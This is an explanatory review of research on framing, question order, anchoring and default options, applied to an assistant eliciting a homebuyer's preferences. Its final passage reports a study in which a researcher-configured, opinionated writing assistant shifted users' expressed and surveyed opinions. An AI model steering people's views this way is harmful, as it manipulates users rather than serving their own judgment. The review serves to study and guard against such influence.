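Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Gaining $20 instead of $10, for example, feels like a bigger difference than gaining $120 instead of $110. In the disease problem, the wording sets the reference point. "Saved" leads people to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" leads them to start from no deaths and count each victim as a loss.

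To see how this reverses the choice, suppose the value of saving lives is the square root of the number saved. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain programme is better. If losses follow the same curve, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so the gamble is better. Tversky and Kahneman also believe that losses hurt more than equal gains please, but the reversal doesn't depend on this, because doubling the weight of every loss gives −40 and −32.7, which still favours the gamble.

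Wording can also hide part of a risk. When Tversky and Kahneman offered people a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the chance of $45. Another group considered a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with no prize. Anyone who got through would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, depending on which they had picked beforehand. The overall chances were the same as the first group's, but 74% picked the $30. They seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain, although they had only a 25% chance of getting it. An assistant could cause the same mistake by asking Mara what she would want "once a seller has accepted", when most of the uncertainty is about whether a seller will accept.

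### What the choice of words tells the listener

McKenzie and Sher argue that a speaker's choice of frame carries information. If so, a health official who says that 200 people will be saved may be hinting that the result is good, and one who says that 400 will die may be hinting that it is bad. People who take the hint will give the same answers as people whose reference point has moved, so the original experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

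The psychologist David Mandel later suspected that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, the certain programme really is better in the "saved" version. With the usual wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose it in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version. When he added the word "exactly" to both, the figures were 59% and 43%. This halved the gap, but the reduction was not statistically significant, with only about 38 people per version. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a class exercise for years. Over two recent years, 63% of his students chose the certain programme in the "saved" version and 25% in the "die" version.

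People may also react to what a description leaves out. "200 people will be saved" omits the deaths and "400 people will die" omits the survivors, while the gamble mentions good and bad outcomes in both versions. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compared 81 variants of the problem and found that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on which outcomes the descriptions mention. They still found a framing effect when the descriptions were complete, but only 97 people saw those versions. A larger replication, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, gave complete descriptions to 477 people and found the effect again.

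A complete description states how many people live and how many die, so guesses about the numbers cannot explain the whole effect. McKenzie's broader point holds, because the speaker still chooses whether to talk about saving or dying. A cleaner test would be to tell people that a coin toss decided the wording, so that they have no reason to treat it as a hint. Under either explanation, the assistant should avoid one-sided wording unless it means to recommend something, because such wording either distorts Mara's answer or gives her a recommendation.

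### Assimilation and contrast

Answering one question can move the answer to the next one closer to the first, which is called assimilation, or further from it, which is called contrast. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll that asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Of those who had just answered whether they approved of President George W. Bush's performance, 88% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 78% of those who had not. Bush was unpopular at the time, so this looks like assimilation. With contrast, thinking about him would have made the rest of the country look better.

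It is hard to predict how one question will affect the answer to the next. Suppose the assistant asks Mara whether she would accept a house that needs rewiring, and she says no. If it then asks about a bad roof, she may stay strict, or the roof may seem minor next to rewiring.

The order of the options matters too, but again the direction of the effect varies. In one experiment in *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012), people who saw two consumer items in quick succession were more likely to choose the first. But in a study by Broukhim and colleagues, people who read or listened to two chatbot replies in turn rated the second more favourably. So if an assistant always lists the cheaper house first, we cannot assume that the order favours that house.

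### The QQ equality

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested a regularity in order effects that they call the quantum question equality, or QQ equality. Take two yes-or-no questions, and count the people who answer them differently from each other, with a yes to one and a no to the other. According to the equality, their share is the same whichever question comes first. *The Quantum Question Equality* writes it in terms of people who give matching answers, which comes to the same thing:

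p(A yes, then B yes) + p(A no, then B no) = p(B yes, then A yes) + p(B no, then A no)

Suppose a survey asks one large group of buyers whether they would accept a house that needs a new roof, and then whether they would accept a 40-minute commute. Another group gets the same questions in the opposite order. These invented results satisfy the equality:

| Answers | Roof question first | Commute question first |
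| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 40% | 50% |
| Yes to the roof, no to the commute | 10% | 5% |
| No to the roof, yes to the commute | 20% | 25% |
| No to both | 30% | 20% |
| **All who accept the roof** | 50% | 55% |
| **All who accept the commute** | 60% | 75% |
| **All who give different answers** | 30% | 30% |

When the commute question comes first, 75% of buyers accept the commute, but only 60% do when it follows the roof question. Acceptance of the roof rises from 50% when that question comes first to 55% when it comes second. Each figure moves towards the other, which is assimilation, yet in both orders 30% of buyers accept one and reject the other. If 30% instead of 25% of the group asked about the commute first had accepted only the commute, and 15% instead of 20% had rejected both, the share with different answers would have been 35% in that group and the equality would have failed.

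Wang and colleagues found strong support for the equality in 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and in two laboratory experiments. The result is impressive because they derived the equality in advance, from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, and could not adjust it to fit the data.

*Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* illustrates a simple, two-dimensional version of the model. An arrow represents the person's state of mind, and each question has its own pair of perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's axis. Giving the answer moves the arrow onto that axis, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from this new position.

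Let θ be the angle between the two "yes" axes, which is also the angle between the two "no" axes. Someone who has just said yes to one question will say yes to the other with probability cos²θ, and someone who has just said no will say no again with the same probability. The total share of matching answers is therefore cos²θ whichever question comes first, and the share of different answers is 1 − cos²θ, which gives the equality. This version is too simple for the invented survey, where 80% of those who accepted the roof then accepted the commute but only 60% of those who rejected the roof then rejected the commute. Models with more dimensions allow these two rates to differ and keep the equality.

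The equality does not predict whether a pair of questions will produce assimilation or contrast, or how large the effect will be. It also holds when order has no effect. Because it describes shares of a population, the assistant cannot use it to infer what Mara would have said if asked in the other order.

Researchers disagree about another part of the model. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) argue that for many questions, we should expect people to repeat an earlier answer even after answering another question in between. They say that conventional quantum theory cannot combine this with order effects. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer, who also co-wrote the 2014 paper, and Wang (2017) tested this by asking 325 people one question, then another, then the first again. The results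 supported their prediction that the question in between would make the repeated answer less certain. If Mara changes an answer when the assistant returns to a topic, the questions in between may be the reason.

*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a review by supporters of quantum models, concludes that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away". Even if this fairly describes how people judge, an assistant about to make a binding offer still has to decide which answer to act on.

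### Experts who were told to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether order and wording affect even people who have thought a lot about the question. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it onto a track where it kills one person. The other story was either Push, where someone shoves a hiker into its path, or Drop, where someone uses a lever to drop a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

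Switch got an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push did. Philosophers were about as sensitive to order as everyone else. Among the 99 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave their two stories the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

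The philosophers were also sensitive to wording. In versions of the disease problem and a similar problem about a nuclear accident, 32% of them chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% when the options described how many would die. For the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but their order and framing effects were no smaller. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who knew the problems well or said they already had stable opinions, but they could have missed modest differences between these subgroups. Rachev and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found a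 smaller framing effect among people who recognised the disease problem. Still, telling Mara to think carefully is unlikely to be enough to prevent these effects.

### When the earlier question teaches something

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object to treating every order effect as a mistake. They separate updating effects, where people answer each case as they go and may learn from earlier ones, from genuine ordering effects, where people answer after seeing every case. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may realise that diverting the boxcar also kills a person, and so rate it more harshly. They also warn that if sensitivity to order were enough to make a judgment unreliable, people could not trust memory, testimony or perception either. A child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl has different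 evidence from one who sees the scowl first.

The boxcar ratings could be updating effects, because participants rated each story before seeing the next. But 77% of the philosophers already knew such problems, so they probably had little to learn from one more. A stricter test is to ask people a question after they have read both stories. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Either 62% or 46% said it was, depending on the order of the stories. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, which did not differ significantly. The evidence that best fits the stricter definition therefore did not replicate, although few participants saw a version close to the original.

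Some changes caused by the order of the questions are worth keeping. If the assistant mentions while asking about roofs that a new one costs $15,000, and Mara then lowers the most she would pay for a house that needs one, she has learned something. If the same question only reminds her of a friend's leaking ceiling, the lower figure may not last. The assistant can ask what changed her mind and whether that reason would have mattered if it had come up later. Her explanation is some evidence, but people are often wrong about what influenced them.

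### Why randomising doesn't help one person

Survey researchers usually deal with order effects by varying the order from one person to the next. This method worked for Broukhim and colleagues because they wanted an average, and varying the order of their chatbot replies kept either reply in a pair from benefiting overall by coming second.

Suppose that buyers state a maximum price $15,000 higher when they discuss the condition of the house first. If a survey gives each order to half of 1,000 buyers, the average falls midway between the two results, so neither order is favored. But Mara answers in only one order. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose it, she still ends up with either the higher or the lower limit, depending on the toss. Even if a survey finds no average effect, the order could still change her answer, since some buyers may have raised their limits by $15,000 while others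 lowered theirs by the same amount.

### Three remedies for a single user

The quickest remedy is to show both frames side by side. This also removes much of the hint in the wording, because the assistant no longer chooses which frame to use. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, people who had just answered a similar problem in the opposite frame split more evenly between the options. Seeing both frames may have weakened the effect of each, or people may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answer. Framing effects persist even with complete descriptions, so showing both frames probably reduces the problem without eliminating it.

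Asking the questions in both orders on separate days can reveal an order effect that a single interview would miss. But Mara may not have time for two interviews, and the results can be hard to interpret, because random error alone can make even people with fairly clear preferences change their answers about a fifth of the time. The first interview may also influence the second. In experiments that Horne and Livengood discuss, judging a single moral dilemma led people to revise a general principle, and the revision lasted for several hours. If Mara is asked again in the reverse order that same afternoon, the first interview may still affect her answers.

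Another option is to list all the topics before asking about any of them, so that Mara can bring her main concerns to mind before she commits to a number. (Query theory gives a reason for this, since earlier answers can suppress later considerations.) But a list may not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman told 150 people to examine two decisions before making either:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
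- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, even though it has the same odds with a larger win ($250) and a smaller loss ($750). When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the combined results, everyone picked the better one.

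Mara could make the same kind of mistake with her limits. Her maximum price, longest commute and worst acceptable roof may each seem reasonable, but she might not want a house that reaches all three. After listing the topics and getting her answers, the assistant should therefore ask whether she would buy such a house.

For a question about risk, showing both frames is the most practical choice. Suppose the assistant needs to know whether it may drop the inspection condition, which lets a buyer withdraw if an inspector finds a serious fault. Sellers prefer offers without one. The assistant could tell Mara that without the condition sellers accept eight offers in ten instead of six, or that with it they reject four in ten instead of two. The second version presents the condition as a cause of losses, and would probably make her readier to give it up. Neither version mentions the faults. The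 assistant could instead show her every outcome, counting from the offer rather than from the seller's acceptance:

| Out of 100 offers | With the inspection condition | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mara gets a sound house | 54 | 72 |
| Mara gets a house with a serious fault | 0 | 8 |
| Mara gets no house | 46 | 20 |

She can now see that dropping the condition would bring 18 more sound houses per 100 offers, and 8 more with serious faults. She might decide to keep the condition for old houses and drop it for new ones. She could not have expressed that by answering yes or no to either one-sided question. The table still puts one column first, so if the answer matters enough and there is time, the assistant can show it to her again the next day with the columns swapped.

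## Numbers shown before the answer: anchoring

A number that people see before answering a question can pull their answers towards it, even when it is irrelevant. Psychologists call such a number an anchor. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw higher numbers gave higher estimates, even though they had watched the numbers come from the wheel.

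That question has a correct answer, which most people have to guess. Mara's maximum price depends on her own wishes and savings, so an unrelated number might affect it less. Economists and psychologists have argued for two decades about whether it does.

### Prices made from social security numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, ran the experiment that started the argument, with 55 business students at MIT.

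1. The students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70 and heard a short description of each, without its price.
2. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into dollars, so that 23 became $23, and said whether they would buy each product at that price.
3. They then stated the most they would pay for each product.
4. A random device decided whether a yes-or-no answer or a stated maximum would count, and each student could end up buying one product for real.

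When a stated maximum counted, the experimenters drew a price at random. The student bought the product at that price if it was below their maximum, and otherwise bought nothing. This rewards honesty, because a student who values a keyboard at $30 may have to pay $35 for it if they say $40, and may miss the chance to buy it for $25 if they say $20.

The table compares the fifth of the students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

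| Product | Average maximum, lowest digits | Average maximum, highest digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students with the highest digits offered two to three and a half times as much as those with the lowest. Yet both groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. More than 95% of individual students did the same.

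Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that prices differ from one another in an orderly way even though their overall level is arbitrary. They suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for the average wine. If the first price falls inside that range, almost anything can determine whether the person accepts it, but the person then treats that decision as a precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine will price the rare one above $25.

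This makes an anchored specification hard to recognise. Mara might offer $15,000 less for a house with a bad roof and $20,000 more for one with a garage. These adjustments seem reasonable, but every offer might be $30,000 higher than if the conversation had begun with a lower number. An assistant that checks only whether her offers are consistent with each other will not detect the problem.

In further experiments, students heard a sample of an unpleasant noise, so they knew what they were pricing, and then named the payment they would require to listen to it again. Those who first considered hearing it for 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those who first considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

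The anchor had less influence on comparisons with other experiences. When students ranked the noise against annoyances such as missing a bus, those whose digits had led them to ask for more money did not rank it as more annoying than other students did. But Ariely and colleagues also found anchoring without money when they asked people how long a noise they would endure to avoid drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People who had first considered one minute of noise would endure 82 seconds on average, and people who had first considered three minutes would endure 162 seconds. An anchor could therefore also shift Mara's commute limit, which is in minutes, though her ranking of two houses may be safer.

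### The dispute over replications

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure with similar products in a UCLA laboratory. They used computer-generated random numbers instead of social security digits, partly because some students in a pilot had been uneasy about giving the digits. Among 78 students who stated buying prices, the correlation between the number and the price was close to zero for all six products, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in Ariely and colleagues' experiment. Selling prices for the products showed at most a faint effect, and 108 students' selling prices for simple lotteries showed none. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small, and that it may disappear when people are familiar with what they are pricing.

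Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who saw the higher anchor asked for 25.2 cents on average and those who saw the lower one 19.6, a gap of 29%, compared with 50% in the original. The difference was not statistically significant. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied that the results were entirely consistent with the original and so did not show a failure to replicate. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for an anchor to lower them.

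The reply is right about the precision of the experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4 to 15 cents. As a share of the lower average, this ranges from a 21% decrease to a 78% increase, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original. In cents, however, the interval excludes the original gap of 20. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing conclusions from one small experiment. A closer comparison is impossible because the original data from the noise experiment are lost.

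Doubts about the data in a 2002 paper on procrastination by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch are now another reason to rely on other teams' data. In August 2026, Simonsohn and colleagues published *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, which presents evidence of fraud in that paper. Retraction Watch covered the 2002 paper's retraction in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged serious anomalies in the data and wrote that the surviving records could not settle the questions about them. None of this concerns the anchoring experiments, and several independent teams have since tested the anchoring effect.

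### The average effect and what changes it

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to find out why the replications disagreed. They varied whether the anchor came from social security digits or a deck of cards, whether the participants were business students in class or students recruited by email, and whether the task was presented as a lesson on measuring demand or openly as an experiment. Anchoring appeared throughout, and none of these differences detectably changed it. Across their studies and three earlier ones, the average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27, and each extra dollar in the anchor raised the stated price by about 23 cents.

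They did find that anchors matter more when they span prices people might plausibly pay. In one of their experiments, $25 and $75 were both above what 91% of students would pay for a box of chocolates, but they spanned most of the range of answers for a keyboard. Fudenberg and colleagues' anchors spanned less of the plausible range than those in the other studies, which may explain a small part of their weak result.

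In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found the same average correlation, 0.27, across 53 studies of buying and selling prices, so the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation between people's answers. Later studies tended to find smaller effects than early ones. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference. The average correlation was 0.21 for random numbers and 0.42 for numbers with some bearing on the item, such as the price another buyer had paid.

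A much larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from judgments of all kinds. Answers given after high and low anchors differed by 0.83 standard deviations on average, and the effect remained large after a correction for publication bias. Li and colleagues' correlation converts to roughly 0.55 on that scale, so preferences seem less susceptible to anchoring than factual estimates. Numbers that people saw but did not compare with anything had little or no effect, so the assistant need not worry about incidental numbers such as house numbers.

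Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, argue that even the average effect for random numbers is misleading. They had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to set an anchor price, so that a six and a four became €6.40. Each person said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then stated the lowest price they would accept. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls asked for €5.79, a difference no larger than chance would produce. In their own meta-analysis of experiments with real payments, they found a clear effect when the anchor was informative or might have seemed so, and none when it was transparently random.

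The disagreement is about which anchors count as random. Li and colleagues count social security digits as random, but Ioannidis and colleagues do not, because about a third of the participants in one earlier experiment thought their digits were informative. They also exclude Yoon and colleagues' cards, because the instructions did not rule out a link between the cards and the true prices. With both excluded, the case for a zero effect rests on two papers, their own and Fudenberg and colleagues'. That evidence is suggestive, but it will be less convincing to a reader who thinks students can recognise a shuffled deck as random. The disagreement makes little difference to Mara, because hardly any of the numbers that come up when she talks to an assistant will come from a die, and most will look as though someone chose them for a reason.

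### Why a number pulls the answer

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic explained how people price bets. On this account, people move from the anchor only as far as the nearest plausible answer. If Mara finds any maximum between $440,000 and $500,000 plausible, she will stop near $500,000 when she starts from $600,000, and near $440,000 when she starts from $400,000. People with less time to adjust should then stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it. In two of the studies, where people answered on a visual scale or by choosing between two options, anchoring disappeared. Röseler and colleagues think researchers should discard the model of one-way adjustment in its current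 form, but expect some other adjustment model to succeed.

Another explanation is selective recall. To decide whether a house could be worth $600,000, Mara thinks of reasons it might be, and those reasons are still on her mind when she names her own figure. This resembles query theory, in which the first question determines what people remember. In an experiment that Yoon and colleagues describe, people considered whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. They recognised words such as "Mercedes" faster after the higher figure and words such as "Golf" faster after the lower one.

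Ioannidis and colleagues favour a third account, in which people treat the anchor as information about what the item is worth. This fits the larger effects of relevant anchors, and it would make anchoring similar to the inferences people draw from a question's wording. But if anchors were only information, their order should not matter. Ariely and colleagues tested this with 44 students, who considered 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in ascending or descending order. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three numbers, yet students who started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who started at 10. If the same holds for Mara, the assistant cannot undo a misleading figure just by mentioning a better one later.

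*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* used a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people to compare the explanations. Anchoring increased when people had to keep something else in mind and decreased when the anchor was less informative. Overall, the results fitted adjustment, or noise in people's judgments, better than selective recall. This is hard to reconcile with Röseler and colleagues' findings, unless adjusting takes effort but does not move steadily in one direction. Because no single explanation accounts for all the evidence, it is safer for the assistant to keep unnecessary numbers out of its questions than to rely on a remedy that assumes one explanation. One such remedy, a page break between the anchor and the question, made little or no difference.

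### Practice and markets

Anchoring did not fade with practice in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiment, as it should have if people discover their preferences through experience, which is Plott's view. Students priced the noise nine times, hearing it again whenever they sold, and the gap between the anchor groups did not close. The gap also persisted when groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid for listening. Bids within each group converged, but on a level that depended on the group's anchor. For a minute of noise, groups anchored at 10 cents bid 67 cents on average, and groups anchored at a dollar bid $2.11.

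The participants in Amsterdam traded their wine in a market where everyone could see all the bids, and their valuations also moved towards those of the people they traded with. Because the die had not influenced them, the experiment could not show whether trading removes anchoring, but it suggests that a market can spread an arbitrary price as easily as correct one. If other buyers in Mara's city have anchored on the same inflated listings, their offers will not help her find her own limit.

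Knowing the product may reduce anchoring more than repeating the task does. In the metastudy, anchors had less effect on people who felt they knew more about the subject. Yet when Yoon and colleagues asked students what they had previously paid for similar products, the anchors had just as much effect as before. Prompting Mara to recall the price of her last flat is therefore unlikely to protect her from anchoring.

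### The anchoring index

To measure anchoring, researchers can give a low number to one group and a high number to another, and calculate the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. Suppose a company that runs buying assistants asks one group of buyers like Mara whether they would pay $400,000 and another group whether they would pay $600,000, then asks both groups for their maximum. If the median maximums are $470,000 and $510,000, the index is 40,000 / 200,000, or 0.20, which is close to the 23 cents per dollar that Yoon and colleagues found.

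Their paper also reports estimates for a factual question, the length of the Mississippi. After anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles, the median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, which gives an index of 0.62. The same calculation with averages instead of medians gives 0.49 for the original noise experiment and 0.14 for the one in Bologna.

To learn how much each anchor moved the answers, the company needs a third group that sees no number, because the index does not separate the two effects. If the median in that group is $480,000, the low anchor lowered answers by $10,000 and the high one raised them by $30,000. In the original noise experiment, students without an anchor asked for 44 cents, close to the low-anchor group's 40 cents, so most of the effect came from the high anchor.

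Small groups give unreliable results. If buyers' maximum prices follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $80,000, an index of 0.20 from two groups of 100 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. With 20 in each group, the margin is ±0.31, so the company could not tell whether the anchors had any effect.

Nobody can calculate a useful index for Mara alone, because she has only one first answer and it may influence the next. Researchers have tried to score individuals by giving them many anchored questions, but Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) found in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* that most of these tests have very low reliability. The assistant therefore has no good way to identify the users who need extra protection.

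### Where anchors hide in an interview

People who design an interview may not notice the numbers in it. Ioannidis and colleagues were unusually careful about them. They explained their selling procedure without a numerical example, and they did not reveal the highest price the random draw could produce, because an earlier experiment had found that people asked for more when that limit was unrealistically high. Li and colleagues left out studies that used lists of prices, since every price on a list can act as an anchor.

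The same caution applies to Mara's interview, as the table shows. The company can test any entry in the table by showing different numbers to different groups of buyers and calculating the index.

| Source | Example | What the assistant can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example figure | "Your maximum, e.g. $500,000" | Leave the box empty |
| Slider | The handle starts at $550,000 | Have her type a figure, or show no handle until she clicks |
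| Price brackets | "Under $400,000", "$400,000 to $600,000", "Over $600,000" | Ask an open question and sort the answers afterwards |
| Yes-or-no question | "Would you go to $520,000?" | Ask for her own figure first |
| Listing prices | She browses houses before stating a limit | Record a limit before she browses, and again afterwards |

Asking Mara whether she would buy a house at a given price can anchor her, since researchers use the same kind of yes-or-no question to create anchors. The assistant can still use such questions if it first asks her for a figure, then tests that figure with houses priced above and below it. An empty box for her maximum is better than a pre-filled one, which would both anchor her and suggest an answer.

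Listing prices are different because Mara needs them to judge what a sound house costs in her city and how much to offer. They don't show what she can afford, so the assistant could work out that limit in monthly payments before showing her any houses. In Li and colleagues' data, anchors had a weaker effect when their unit or scale differed from the answer's. The average correlation was 0.14 and the true value might be zero, but only six studies tested this.

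Suppose Mara has $80,000 saved and can pay $2,400 a month. At 6% interest over 30 years, she can borrow about $400,000 and spend $480,000 on a house. If she browses for an evening and comes back with a maximum of $520,000, the assistant can tell her that the extra $40,000 would add $240 a month and ask what she would give up to pay it. She may have learned that sound houses cost more than she thought and decided to cut back elsewhere. If she cannot say where the money would come from, the assistant should keep to $480,000 until she can.

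## Suggested answers, defaults and leading questions

Besides showing Mara numbers, an assistant can propose an answer. It can tick a box for her, finish a sentence she has started, or ask "You'd want a garage, wouldn't you?" Each of these is a suggestion, meaning an answer offered for her to accept. Suggestions save people from writing a long list of requirements from scratch and remind them of things they would have forgotten. But if Mara accepts most of her list instead of writing it, the list may describe the house the assistant suggested better than the house she wants.

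### Why people accept a suggestion

Suppose the form where Mara lists her requirements already has "garage" ticked, and she leaves it ticked. She may not have bothered to change it, which is more likely if the form has fifty boxes. She may have taken the tick as advice from an assistant that is well informed about the market. Or the tick may have made her think of icy windscreens before the cost of a garage, so she now has reasons to want one.

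A company could find out which explanation is right by changing the form for some groups of buyers.

| Why buyers keep the tick | Test | Result if this is the only reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing it takes effort | Have them answer again on a blank form | The tick no longer makes a difference |
| They take it as advice | Tell them that a coin toss decided which boxes to tick | The tick makes no difference |
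| It brings reasons for a garage to mind | Have them list their thoughts before they answer | They list more reasons for a garage, and list them earlier, than buyers who saw an empty box |

### Advance directives with the answers filled in

Some of the best evidence on defaults comes from advance directives, in which people say what care they want if they become too ill to decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 patients with incurable lung and other chest diseases. One version had an X beside the options for relieving pain and declining life-sustaining treatment, another had the options for extending life marked, and a third had nothing marked. Patients could reject a marked option by crossing it out and initialling a different one. The table shows the choices of patients who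 returned a completed form.

| Patient's choice | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort as the overall goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| No feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| No cardiopulmonary resuscitation | 42% | 32% | 20% |

An investigator then phoned the 95 patients who had returned a form, explained the defaults, read each patient's choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two reconsidered. One sent in a new directive that changed only who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent one. Two months later, patients were equally satisfied with their planning whichever form they had received. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life.

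That may be too strong. A completed directive needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary, so patients may not have wanted to go through the process again. And 43% of those whose form favoured life extension crossed that option out and chose comfort, which suggests that many of them had a firm preference. The sample was also small, and 28% of patients never returned a form.

A larger trial led by Halpern, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), found a similar pattern. Among 264 patients who returned valid forms, 63.5% chose comfort when it was the default, 49.5% when there was no default, and 37.5% when life extension was the default. But the defaults did not detectably change the care patients later received or how many days they spent out of hospital.

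In the 2013 experiment, the default was also the first option listed, so order could explain part of its effect. *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of 179 Chinese cancer patients, tested order separately. Defaults affected choices about life support, but order did not. Order did affect choices about palliative care.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, came closest to separating the reasons people accept defaults. They gave 1,027 people, many of them older and highly educated, an imaginary directive with either comfort or prolonging life already selected. Some learned about the defaults before filling it in and others afterwards. Everyone was told that other participants had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to take their own as advice. Participants then answered again on a form with no defaults, where keeping an answer took about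 as much work as changing it. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis.

| Situation | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet told about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Told afterwards, then given a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

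The first and last rows describe the same people. Removing the recommendation and most of the effort closed only about a third of the gap. The default may have given people new reasons for their answer, but Loewenstein and colleagues point out that people may also have been too lazy to think again, or have wanted to be consistent. Asking people to list their thoughts would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

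The defaults had no effect on the participants' overall goal. At least three-quarters chose comfort in every group, which suggests that defaults matter less when people already know what they want. A pre-ticked box probably wouldn't change Mara's commute limit, but it might change her views on garages.

### Writing assistants that take a side

A writing assistant can make a suggestion every time the writer pauses. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant, which was based on the now outdated model GPT-3, shifted both the opinions people expressed in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

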